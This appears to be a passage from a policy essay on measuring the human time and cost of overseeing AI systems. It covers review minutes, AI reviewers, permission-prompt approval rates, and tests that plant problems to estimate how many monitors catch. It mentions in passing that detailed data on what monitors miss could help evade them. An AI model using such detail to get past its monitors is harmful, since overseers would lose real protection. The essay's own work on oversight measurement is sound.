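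Giving evaluators more access doesn't guarantee that more will be disclosed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Developers could likewise mark a line on the reporting sheet "withheld" instead of leaving it out. Confidentiality seems a weaker reason to withhold reviewer minutes or median delays than to withhold technical research results, although a detailed breakdown of what monitors miss could help someone evade them.

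### Objections to full accounting

A complete account should include human time, despite the argument that AI reviewers will soon make it negligible. Automated checks can replace a lot of it. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a commentary by the software company Unless on Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, argues that firms should stop asking people to approve each action and instead have the system enforce limits set in advance. This would reduce the time spent per action, but people would still have to set the limits, revise them when the work changes and check that they hold.

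Suppose an AI reviewer takes over the example firm's 200 daily reviews and passes the 20 hardest to people, who spend 40 minutes on each, or 800 minutes a day. If one engineer works full time on keeping the AI reviewer reliable, the total is 1,280 minutes, compared with 2,100 for review and tool upkeep now. But if the number of tasks grows fivefold and the same share goes to people, the total rises to 4,480 minutes. Human time becomes negligible only if the share of tasks passed to people falls much faster than the number of tasks grows.

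So far, people still have plenty to check despite rapid automation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model produced more code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. If the human time spent on oversight does become negligible, a firm that measures it will be able to show this.

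Prices go out of date quickly, so the sheet lists them separately. If the cost of an automated check fell from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, the example firm's computing bill would fall from $200 a day to $20, and the firm would need to change one number on the sheet. Quantities can also go out of date, because a new model may produce longer tasks or clearer explanations, and either would change the minutes per review. The sheet should therefore name the model and the month of measurement.

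Hired test reviewers may behave differently from a firm's own staff. Having little at stake may have made the paid testers in Anthropic's trial careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Real users' approval rates, which Anthropic put at 93% in March 2026 and later at 97%, can't show whether those users are more careful than the testers without a count of the dangerous commands.

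A firm can test for a large difference between hired reviewers and its own staff with little staff time. If hired reviewers notice half of the planted problems, the firm could plant 20 similar ones among its staff's reviews, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to check at 10 minutes each. If staff noticed 18, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 70% to 97%, so the hired reviewers' 50% would clearly be too low an estimate for staff. If staff noticed 12, the test would be too small to tell the two groups apart. Review times need a similar comparison, because people who don't know the firm's software may take longer over the same task.

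Small studies can't measure everything, and they don't need to. *Service Costing in Government*, UK government guidance, advises analysts to establish, before collecting data, what decision a costing will inform and who will use it. Where information is missing, they should record the gap and explain how it affects the result. A study that compares two monitors under the same audit budget may not need training costs, but it must define a task and, if the monitors select different kinds of work, time a sample of reviews.

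Rough figures are often good enough. Management And Accounting Web describes the aim of time-driven costing as "approximately right, not perfectly accurate". A researcher with three reviewers could ask them to note when they start and finish each case, and could mark hiring, tools and delay as "not measured". An unmeasured detection rate deserves more thought. If a study assumes that reviewers notice every harmful task when they notice only half, it will report twice as much protection as review provides.
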